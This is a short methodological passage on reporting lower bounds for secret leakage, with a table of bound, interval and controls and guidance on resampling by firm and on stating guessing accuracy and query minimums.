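| Bound | H(T) minus the decoder's log loss, with 1% uniform probability mixed in |
| Split | By instance; 1,000 held-out secrets, scored once after all choices were final |
| Interval | Log loss 1.20 bits, Hoeffding margin 0.51 bits; leakage at least 4.93 bits at 95% confidence |
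| Controls | Average of 19 shuffled runs not above zero; dummy target not above zero; at least 80% of each planted leak recovered |
| Direction of error | The true leakage may be higher, so the figure doesn't support a minimum error rate for observers or a minimum number of queries |

The interval should reflect the number of independent units. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* runs three random seeds for each of its 60 firms and computes 95% intervals by resampling whole firms, rather than treating the 180 results as independent.

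If the report also makes a claim about guessing, it should give the reader's held-out accuracy with its own interval and the number of guesses allowed. If it gives a minimum number of queries, it should state the upper bound on leakage from which that minimum is derived, and whether the bound still applies when an observer chooses each query after reading the earlier answers.
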